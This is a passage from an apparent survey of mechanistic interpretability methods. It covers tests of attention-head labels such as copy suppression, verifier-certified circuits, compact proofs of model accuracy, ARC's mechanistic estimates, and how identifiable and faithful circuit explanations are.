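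Beating zero ablation isn't enough either, since a head may contribute something useful that hardly depends on the text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced each head's attention with its own average over many texts. In BERT and two related models, they could usually do this to half the heads with no major loss. With every head replaced, performance fell by 8% on average. For one of these models, RoBERTa-base, they also compared the averages with zeros:

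| Attention in every head | Score for finding names in text |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 |
| Constant average | 0.89 |
| Zero | 0.57 |

They trained a new classifier on top of the model each time, which may have made up for some of the damage, and none of these models predicts text from left to right. Still, a fixed pattern that ignores the words accounts for the gap between 0.57 and 0.89. A label like "previous token" describes exactly this kind of pattern. An induction program should have to beat the head's average attention by a clear margin, especially on text with repetition.

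### Only half of a label

Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of heads. This claim is too strong, because the programs replace only the attention weights. The head's original OV circuit still determines what the head writes. As with prefix matching, a head could therefore pass as an induction head without copying anything.

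*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) describes heads that attend to the subject of a relation and raise the logits of its object, and links them to the emergence of in-context learning. A program could predict every attention weight of these heads correctly without showing that they recall a related word instead of copying the word they attend to.

The output half is also harder to write down. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) derives rules such as "Vancouver … speaks → English" from a model's weights. When the head reads its input directly from token embeddings, the tokens on the attention side can be derived from the weights. But the output side may be a feature with no formal description, and one suggested solution is to describe it from examples.

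### Programs written for other heads

For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program in the library was one Claude had written for a different head. For TinyLlama, the figure was 99.9%.

Some of this is expected by chance. If all 144 GPT-2 programs were equally good, a head's own program would be the best match about once in 144 tries, and another program would win for 99.3% of heads. In fact, six heads had their own program as the best match, when chance would give one. In TinyLlama, another program won for 99.9% of the 704 heads, leaving one, as expected by chance. Many programs are also near-copies of each other, so a head's own program could lose narrowly, but the average margin is 15 points in GPT-2 and 39 in TinyLlama.

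The fact that a program was written from a head's examples is therefore poor evidence that it describes the head. Claude saw examples from one head and wrote a plausible account of them, but another program usually fitted the head better. Human experts who name a head after looking at its attention patterns do much the same, generally without a library of rival labels for comparison.

Several heads can share a program without a problem, since "induction" is meant to apply to many heads. But a head's label under this method is only the best program in the current library, so adding one good program could relabel dozens of heads without any change to the model. A label is more credible when its program beats the other candidates by a wide margin and does so on inputs where they disagree. Hayes and colleagues also assign one program to each head, although their earlier project page listed as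 an open question whether a head does the same thing in every kind of sentence.

### Removing everything a label doesn't cover

McDougall and colleagues had already tested both halves of a label in their study of L10H7, the "negative name mover" that they relabelled as a copy-suppression head. They kept the real head and deleted every part of its output that the new label couldn't account for, rather than writing a replacement from scratch.

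In "All's fair in love and", the head's output at "and" is a sum of contributions from the earlier tokens. The ablation works as follows:

1. Rank the earlier tokens by how strongly the model already expects each one to come next, judging by the residual stream before L10H7 runs. Keep the contributions from the top 5%, here "love", and replace the others with averages.
2. From what "love" contributes, keep only the part that directly changes the logit of "love", and only if it lowers it.

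To score the result, McDougall and colleagues used KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. They compared the damage from this ablation with the damage from mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output:

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept / divergence with the head ablated)

| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
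| Only on which tokens the head reads from | 95.2% |
| Only on what it writes | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |
| Both, for the 1% of predictions where the head matters most | 88.1% |

The headline figure of 76.9% depends on how the effect is measured. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but 45% when measured by the absolute change on each prediction. L10H7 makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better, so errors in both directions can cancel in an average. When the team applied the same ablation to the other heads in the last three layers, L10H7 had the highest score, but many others scored above 50%, even though few of them suppress anything. L10H7's margin over those heads is therefore better evidence for the label than the 76.9% itself.

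The restriction on attention is also mild, because it limits which tokens the head can read from but keeps the head's real attention weights for those that remain. In a stricter test, the team left the OV circuit alone and recomputed the attention to each token using only how strongly the model was predicting that token. This preserved just 25% of the effect. The team raised this to 61% by also counting related word forms and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary, or about 100,000 numbers for GPT-2. Much of the description is then in the fitted numbers rather than in the words "copy suppression". In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the project, the team names its poor understanding of what drives the head's attention as the main limitation.

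L10H7 can suppress other forms of the word it attends to, which suggests that the label could still be improved. After "Wrap up the salmon fillets", for example, it suppresses "wrapping". In 42% of the cases the team examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close variant of the attended one, such as a plural or a capitalised form. The team speculates that "semantic copy suppression" would be a better name.

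### What happened to the old label

The label "negative name mover" accurately described L10H7 on the IOI prompts. On repeated random tokens, the head lowers the logit of the token that induction would predict, and its anti-induction score is the strongest of any head in GPT-2 small. Someone who had started from that test would have named it differently. The label "copy suppression" covers both behaviors, which is a better reason to prefer it than any single percentage.

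The new label has also been useful in other work. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher and colleagues studied heads that help a model state a fact it has learned when the prompt contradicts it. Strengthening these heads could also suppress correct facts, so they appeared to suppress copying in general, which a label like "fact-promoting head" would have hidden.

Relabelling didn't settle why the head exists. Wang and colleagues had guessed that negative name movers help the model hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues found that removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, which fits that guess, but they think the effect may be incidental.

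People can keep using a label after evidence has turned up against it. Haklay and colleagues include an answer from GPT-5 that still lists L10H7 as a negative name mover and adds that it suppresses the subject's name. In the original study, the head mainly attended to and suppressed the other name, which was the correct answer.

### Models that work around the program

A replacement test assumes that the model uses the program. Backup heads make this doubtful, because they could compensate for a wrong program that replaces a name mover.

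Retraining makes the problem worse. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, installed programs in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters that chooses the right closing quotation mark or bracket. He accepted a program if the model gave the right answer on every input, even if the program's attention table differed from the head's. He then trained the model further to repair any damage:

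- Ordinary retraining restored the behaviour almost perfectly in one run, but the model had learned to bypass the program.
- Training that made each replaced head individually important moved the mechanism into another head further on.
- Training that suppressed the heads jointly as well as one at a time finally made the programs necessary, after Somani had replaced the new head with a program too.

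For a model the size of GPT-2 small, Somani froze every parameter except those that carry the program's own output. Retraining then can't create a new route around the program, because removing the program also removes everything retraining changed. A route that existed before retraining can survive, and he measures it separately. However, the evidence now concerns a model he rebuilt around the label, and the original may have worked differently.

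## Proving a circuit claim

Most of the tests so far ran a model on a sample of inputs, so a circuit or label could still fail on an input that nobody tried. A proof covers every input in a stated domain. If the domain is small, a computer can prove a claim by checking every input. But GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^65 prompts of the same length as the one about Mary and John, and an image whose pixels vary continuously has infinitely many variants. For domains like these, a proof has to handle many inputs at once.

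### Certifying that a circuit agrees with its model

Software called a neural network verifier can produce such proofs. Given a network, a set of inputs and a kind of output that should never occur, it tries to prove that no input in the set produces that kind of output. It usually works with ranges instead of single values. For example, if a neuron's input lies between −0.2 and 0.3 and the neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, its output lies between 0 and 0.3. The verifier carries such ranges through to the network's output.

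Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits in image classifiers. They define two guarantees:

- Input robustness: hold everything outside the circuit at fixed values, such as zero. For every image within a small distance of the chosen ones, the circuit's output must stay within a tolerance δ of the full model's.
- Patching robustness: keep the chosen image, but give everything outside the circuit the activations it would have on some other image in the domain. Whichever image supplies them, the circuit's output must stay within δ of the full model's.

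Patching robustness is activation patching with every possible source instead of a few sampled ones.

A verifier normally checks one network, but these guarantees compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image. For patching robustness, they receive different images, and the circuit's half takes its missing activations from the full model's half. Checking the halves separately would be much less useful because, if both outputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the ranges alone can't rule out a difference of 0.2, even if the outputs are always equal.

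To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing each component in turn, leaving it out if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same algorithm using an ordinary test on sampled images. They found 100 circuits each way for each dataset:

| Images | Average size, sampled test | Average size, certified | Sampled-test circuits that were input-robust | Time per certified circuit |
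|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits are robust, but only because the algorithm rejects any removal it can't certify. Most circuits that passed the sampled test failed on some nearby image, and adding one to three components fixed this. The sampled test took under a third of a second.

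Circuits found with zero or mean ablation had a similar weakness, since only 33% to 63% of them were patching-robust, depending on the dataset and the method. Certified circuits were about the same size, and slightly smaller for handwritten digits.

These guarantees cover small neighbourhoods around particular images, not all images of traffic signs. A circuit also fails if it disagrees with the model on any image in the neighbourhood, even one that no camera would produce.

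### Four grades of minimality

A small circuit is easier to interpret, but there are several ways to define "as small as possible". Hadad and colleagues distinguish four, using a toy network with two input bits, x1 and x2. Its six components compute:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so two equal values cancel. The network combines all six components with XOR, and everything cancels except x2. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x2 for every input.

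| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | All six: removing v1 breaks it, although v6 does nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3: removing only v2 or only v3 leaves an x1 that nothing cancels |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4: x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) = x2 |
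| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v1 |

(Hadad and colleagues illustrate the weakest grade with v1 to v5, but that circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output.)

Removing components one at a time can get stuck at v1, v2 and v3, because reaching a smaller working circuit requires removing v2 and v3 together. This happens because adding a component can break a working circuit, as adding v2 to v1 does. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components can't break a working circuit if the circuit must satisfy both guarantees, the patching domain includes the input domain, and mixing activations that the network can produce always gives activations it can also produce. One pass through the components then always ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

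Finding the smallest possible circuit is harder. The team looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest collection with a member from every blocking set is a smallest circuit. In the experiments, the team searched only for blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower limit on circuit size. Some of the circuits it had found by removing components one at a time were exactly that size, so no smaller circuit could have satisfied the guarantees.

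These certificates cover only agreement and size, so, like the scores for the IOI circuit, they don't test functional labels. In the toy network, v1 passes on x2 directly, while v2 and v4 compute it by cancelling x1. Both circuits agree with the model on every input, so a verifier would certify either one.

Somani gets closer to checking a label by comparing a circuit with a reference program. A solver checks whether the two make the same decision on every input in a declared domain, whether each remaining connection is necessary, and whether irrelevant changes to the input leave the circuit's behaviour unchanged. If the circuit is too complicated to encode, the solver can check a simpler stand-in, but the proof then applies only to the stand-in. As with IIA, the comparison covers only the final decision, not the steps that lead to it.

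### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses human explanations of a model to help prove statements of the form "this model is right on at least b% of all inputs". Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. At the other extreme, b = 0 is trivial to prove. An explanation helps between these extremes by showing which cases a proof can safely treat together.

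Each proof consists of a program that computes b from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the program never overstates the accuracy of any model with that architecture. A wrong explanation therefore can't lead to a false theorem, but it leads to a weak one, because the program assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values do the most harm. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

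Their task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 transformers on it from different random starting points, each with one attention head and no MLP, and average accuracy was 99.92%. By examining one model, they arrived at a two-part explanation, and then confirmed it with measurements on all 151:

1. The QK circuit attends more to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4.
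2. The OV circuit copies the number that the head attends to.

For instance, given 3, 17, 20 and 18, the head should put about 90% of its attention on 20, 8% on 18 and 2% on 17.

The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Here are four of them:

| Strategy | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
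| Cubic | The QK, OV and direct paths are separate, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | Also, attention grows with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Low-rank | Also, simple approximations describe the QK circuit and the direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |

The cubic proof saves the most work because the program needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. A head's output is a weighted average of what it reads, so if the model is right on simpler sequences such as (3, 3, 20, 18) and (17, 17, 20, 18), it must also be right on (3, 17, 20, 18).

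The researchers measure understanding by counting how many numbers someone who accepts the explanation would still need to describe the model's behaviour completely. Brute force leaves about a billion numbers, one for each of 64 logits on each of 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave 4,000 to 8,000. Across strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer.

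The guarantee also depended on how accurate the explanation was. The low-rank proofs treat the QK circuit as if it responded only to a number's size, which is closer to true for some of the 151 models than for others. With the same proof strategy, guarantees were generally better for the models that fit this description more closely. But even for the strategy with the clearest trend, how well a model fit explained only 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

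Of the explanation's two parts, "attends to larger numbers" shortened the proof but "copies" did not. The copying label is accurate for all but roughly the seven smallest numbers, and one of those is the correct answer in only about one sequence in 7,000. Yet the team found no way to bound the OV circuit's behaviour without multiplying out its matrices in full. They think this is partly because they didn't understand how the weights produce the copying. A shorter proof would have needed that understanding, which the label doesn't provide. Causal tests like those used on name movers wouldn't reveal that it was missing.

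*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. The guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy, and the proof's length measures its simplicity. Later work on networks that learned group operations found that a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for the same length. But there is no rule for weighing the guarantee against length. A 34-million-step proof that guarantees 95% and a 2-million-step proof that guarantees 70% are both useful, and somebody has to decide which explanation is better.

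The grade also depends on how well someone turns the explanation into a proof. Suppose two parts of a model depend on the same number. When it is 1, they contribute 5 and 0, and when it is 2, they contribute 0 and 5. The total is always 5, but adding each part's minimum gives a lower bound of 0. A technique that narrows this kind of gap raised the subcubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations. A poor guarantee may therefore come from a loose proof rather than a bad explanation.

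### Small errors and worst cases

The main obstacle to proving claims about larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. An explanation is always approximate, and each approximation leaves a small error with no pattern that anyone can describe. In practice, these errors mostly cancel. If 10,000 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically about 1 in size. But a proof has to allow for the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 100.

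The problem appeared even in the one-layer models. The QK circuit is a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of the product has a small error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. In the low-rank proof, a cruder bound on the leftovers reduced the guarantee from 61.0% to 0.0003%, although the explanation was the same.

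Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a limit on a network's error one layer at a time:

error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K = 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the upper limit on the total error after 12 layers is about 410.

The paper shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes activations in many layers with one shared set of features. This avoids writing a new proof by hand for each model, identified in the paper as the key bottleneck. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the proof gives a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. The limit comes partly from neurons that respond to several features at once, since the proof treats each neuron as if all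 its input came from its strongest feature. When the crosscoder was trained to concentrate each neuron's input on one feature, keeping only the strongest feature preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, up from 10%.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise does not build up. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

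### Explanations that nobody has to understand

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, has taken up this idea and dropped the requirement that a person understand the explanation. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* argued that an explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it to predict the network's behaviour.

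Under the current definition, given in the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, an explanation of a trained model is a "mechanistic" estimate of the model's loss. A mechanistic estimate works forward from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1, a rough analysis gives no reason to expect any 1s, and 100 trial inputs all give 1. Sampling would suggest an average output of 1. A mechanistic estimate would add only those 100 cases to its total, because nothing in the analysis connects them to the untested inputs.

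ARC scores an estimate in two ways. The first compares its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The second, surprise accounting, measures how surprising the result remains given the explanation, in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss.

The smallest model in *AlgZoo* shows how this works. It has 10 parameters, reads two numbers and gives the position of the second largest, which here is simply the smaller one. Its decision depends on whether a × (first number) − b × (second number) is positive, where a and b take different values in six regions of the input space. In the two regions that contain the close calls, a and b have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The surprise came to 40 bits:

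- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 parameters and the sizes of four of them;
- 4 bits for which of a and b is larger in the other four regions;
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the two regions with close calls, at 11 bits each.

ARC counts a model as fully understood if the surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied. It judges 40 bits plausible for this model but did not calculate that figure.

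ARC thinks it more or less understands a 32-parameter model too, but not a 432-parameter model that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers can describe five of its 16 neurons well. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. They used the idea to build a model by hand that reaches 99%. By the standards of most circuit research, these would be five good labels. ARC considers the explanation incomplete because nobody has turned it into a good estimate of the trained model's accuracy. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described matching sampling as surprisingly difficult for models with dozens to hundreds of parameters.

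ARC's wider conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a suitable explanation always lets a mechanistic estimate do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of weights. In an early version, the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC fixed this by having the estimator predict the average output for a randomly chosen part of the input, so that storing a single number isn't enough.

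The strongest result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) describes each layer's activations with averages, variances and higher-order statistics, and calculates how the next layer changes them. For example, if a neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating that average from 100 samples would typically give an error of about 0.06.

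For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for polynomial activation functions and sufficiently precise estimates, the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width. The theorem concerns the average error over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular network.

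Random weights contain no learned algorithm, so this result doesn't yet involve explaining anything. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that they don't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying learned structure and using it to improve an estimate. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who came back to lead ARC that year, divides the programme into two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

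This approach removes human judgement from the explanation, but people must still judge what counts as "mechanistic", a word ARC admits it can't define. It also doesn't provide functional labels, since even a very good estimate of GPT-2's accuracy on the IOI task need not contain anything that corresponds to "name mover". In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about avoiding human judgement while keeping functional labels. They also score explanations by faithfulness and complexity, but they derive conditions under which compressing a model's description should make its explanation more concise and closer to human concepts.

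### How far proofs reach in 2026

Certified circuits and compact proofs are still limited to small models, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), and work on larger models proves less.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) scales to GPT-2 by testing whether a circuit-finding algorithm would choose the same components on a different set of examples. It runs the algorithm on many random subsets of the dataset and reuses earlier calculations, so 1,000 subsets take only about 2.4 times the usual computing time. This certifies that the localisation claim is stable, but not that the circuit agrees with the model on new inputs.

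Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give what they believe are the first formal guarantees for interpretations of large language models. They study sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate part of a model using features that are easier to label, and prove limits on how much the imitation can differ from the original when someone rewords a sentence. The proofs cover one layer at a time, mainly in GPT-2. Verifiers can't yet follow a set of rewordings through the whole model, so they build the set of activations that each proof covers around activations from sampled rewordings. As a result, the guarantee doesn't cover every possible rewording.

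Retraining a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with verification in mind reduced the proven error limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20. GPT-2's own sensitivity to small changes may be part of the reason, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time. Stability also isn't enough, because an autoencoder that always activated the same features would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. The proofs don't cover the feature labels, which another language model writes by summarising the inputs that activate each feature.

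AI systems can now do much of the proof-writing. Ladner and Althoff used AI to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI agents could also write a separate compact proof for each new model. That would remove one bottleneck, but it would help with structureless noise only if there are short arguments about it that people have missed.

*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) uses Lean to check proofs about what one-layer attention models can compute on true-or-false inputs. The theorems describe the architecture rather than any trained model, but they could show whether a computation has to be spread over several heads or whether that is just one solution found in training. A human expert checks that each formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language. For a label such as "name mover",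 the expert would have to decide whether the formal definition matches what researchers mean by the name.

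## Checking whether other circuits or labels fit equally well

A verifier can certify that a circuit agrees with its model on every input in a domain, but it might also certify a different circuit. For example, in the toy XOR network of Hadad and colleagues, one component alone reproduces the output, and so do two others together. A label has the same problem if a rival label passes all the same tests.

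Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. In the model y = (a + b)x, no amount of data can distinguish a = 1 and b = 2 from a = 2 and b = 1, because only the sum affects y. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable if no other explanation meets the researchers' chosen criteria. Two explanations are rivals if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

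### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They looked for explanations in both of the usual ways.

They started with circuits, testing every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then labelled each neuron with a logic gate, reading its activation as on or off and requiring the gate to fit the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit allowed an average of 535.8 complete sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

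Researchers took two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that matched either one with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In another XOR network, they tried all 56 formulas up to a fixed depth, and four matched perfectly, in 12 different arrangements.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger but also do far more, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

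### One neuron with two labels

These totals mix serious disagreements with trivial ones. One circuit in the second XOR network has four hidden neurons and 24 valid sets of labels. Here is one set, with the neurons numbered N1 to N4:

- N1 is on unless both inputs are 1.
- N2 is on only if both inputs are 0.
- N3 is on unless N1 is on and N2 is off.
- N4 is on if N1 or N2 is on.
- The output is on if N4 is on and N3 is off.

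Another valid set is identical except that N4 "copies N1". The two labels for N4 agree on every input:

| Inputs | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 as "N1 or N2" | N4 as "copies N1" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | on | on | on | on | on | off |
| 0, 1 | on | off | off | on | on | on |
| 1, 0 | on | off | off | on | on | on |
| 1, 1 | off | off | on | off | off | off |

They would disagree only if N1 were off and N2 on, but that would require both inputs to be 1 and both to be 0.

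An interchange intervention can create this impossible state by running the network on (1, 1), which turns N1 off, and giving N2 its activation from (0, 0). N4 should then turn on under one label and stay off under the other. But N3 should be on under both, which keeps the output off whatever N4 does. Both labels also imply the same output in every other test that swaps one neuron and checks only the output, so they get the same IIA.

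To tell the two labels apart by the network's answer, a researcher would also have to swap in N3's "off" value from (0, 1). The output should then follow N4. Reading N4 directly after the first swap would also work. Either test would show what N4 does in a state that the network never enters by itself, so the researcher has to decide whether a label should cover such states. If it shouldn't, "N1 or N2" and "copies N1" describe the same function, and the count of 24 includes some duplicates.

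N1 fits two labels, depending on the cutoff for counting it as on. With a cutoff of −0.003, it is on unless both inputs are 1, and with a cutoff of 0.321, it is on only if both inputs are 0. Both cutoffs work because N1 has three levels of activation, for two, one or no 1s in the input. N2 also has three levels, so the two neurons can swap labels, and do so in half of the 24 sets. The label "counts the 1s" would fit both neurons and resolve the tie, but the search included only on-or-off gates. A tie between labels can therefore mean that the vocabulary lacks a better one.

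Ties like the one between "copies names" and "copies capitalised words" are easier to break than those for XOR, because researchers can try new prompts. XOR has only four inputs, and Méloux and colleagues had already used them all.

### 75 circuits for one copying task

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeats the same search many times and checks whether the resulting circuits differ in what they do.

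The task is a strict form of induction. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten distractors. The first five words then appear again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers ran ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a model's connections and removes each one that barely affects the output, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they used words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixed control. They ran each search three times with new prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

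The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The circuits also seemed to depend on word frequency. Those found with rarer words were larger and got 92.1% of the prompts with more common words right, while those found with more common words got only 71.7% right on rarer ones. Someone who had searched once per band could easily have concluded that the model uses a special circuit for rare words.

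The researchers tested this idea by transfer:

1. Keep only the connections that the search found in all five conditions.
2. Add the connections that it found in just one condition, such as the rarest words.
3. Compare the gain in accuracy on that condition with the gain on the other four.

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. The gain on the other conditions was therefore 97% as large as the gain on the connections' own condition, and this ratio ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models. The connections labelled "rare-word" improved accuracy, but the improvement was barely specific to rare words. The researchers call this mismatch between label and effect phantom specialisation, and they found it again in a smaller study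 of subject–verb agreement.

In every model, the original condition still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. The advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also removed nearly all of the larger models' accuracy, so there was little left to compare.

A test that finds no difference might be unable to detect one, so the researchers also built a case with a known difference. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that the memorised answers depended on MLPs.

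The search and transfer test detected the difference in all six. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other, while circuits from repeated searches on the same rule transferred almost perfectly. This makes the result for word frequency more convincing. However, two rules that rely on different kinds of component are an easy case, and the test could miss subtler specialisation in a pretrained model. It also can't detect specialisation by token position or among the features inside a component.

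These results are more encouraging for labels than the ones from the XOR networks. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head had connections in the core common to all five conditions. The circuits changed from one search to the next, but "induction" described all of them. Méloux and colleagues would still count such circuits as rivals because they occupy different parts of the model, but they aren't rivals for someone who only wants to know what the model computes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that the opposite can also happen. Franco and colleagues found that the same name mover can carry different internal signals for different sentence templates.

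### A circuit's score depends on the ablation

A label like "name mover" usually rests on a localisation claim, and the evidence for that claim may be weaker than its score suggests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares how seven earlier studies ablated components and finds that no two used the same method. It then retests the IOI circuit, which achieved 87% of GPT-2 small's performance in the original study.

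Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. In the version that best matched the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating with activations from other prompts instead of averages, or at every token position, tended to lower the score. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Take two prompts with invented logit differences:

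| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

Dividing the averages gives 100%, while averaging the percentages gives 137.5%. The IOI study divided the averages, which in this example gives a perfect score to a circuit that matches the model on neither prompt. The real circuit has a similar weakness, because its score varies widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst case as well as the average.

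Some of these disagreements arise because different ablations remove different information. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right one. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name.

Which circuit counts as correct depends on the ablation that defines the task, as Miller and colleagues showed with tiny transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known algorithms. In one of them, a certain connection carries nothing useful except each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore does no harm, but setting it to zero does. Earlier researchers had treated the connections needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit, then graded search algorithms that used activations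 from other inputs, so the algorithms appeared to miss parts of it. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms found it perfectly.

Later work found that the choice of which connections to keep during a test can change a score even more. Many studies list the components in a circuit and then keep every connection leaving them. A stricter test keeps only the connections that the search selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies both tests to the core common to all five conditions. In the largest model, the core's accuracy is about 12% on the strict test and about 97% on the lenient one. That gap is 85 percentage points, compared with 22 in the smallest model. The core scores higher on the lenient test because connections outside it also contribute to the result.

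### Published circuits against stricter tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as to fall short of it. They allowed a probability between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
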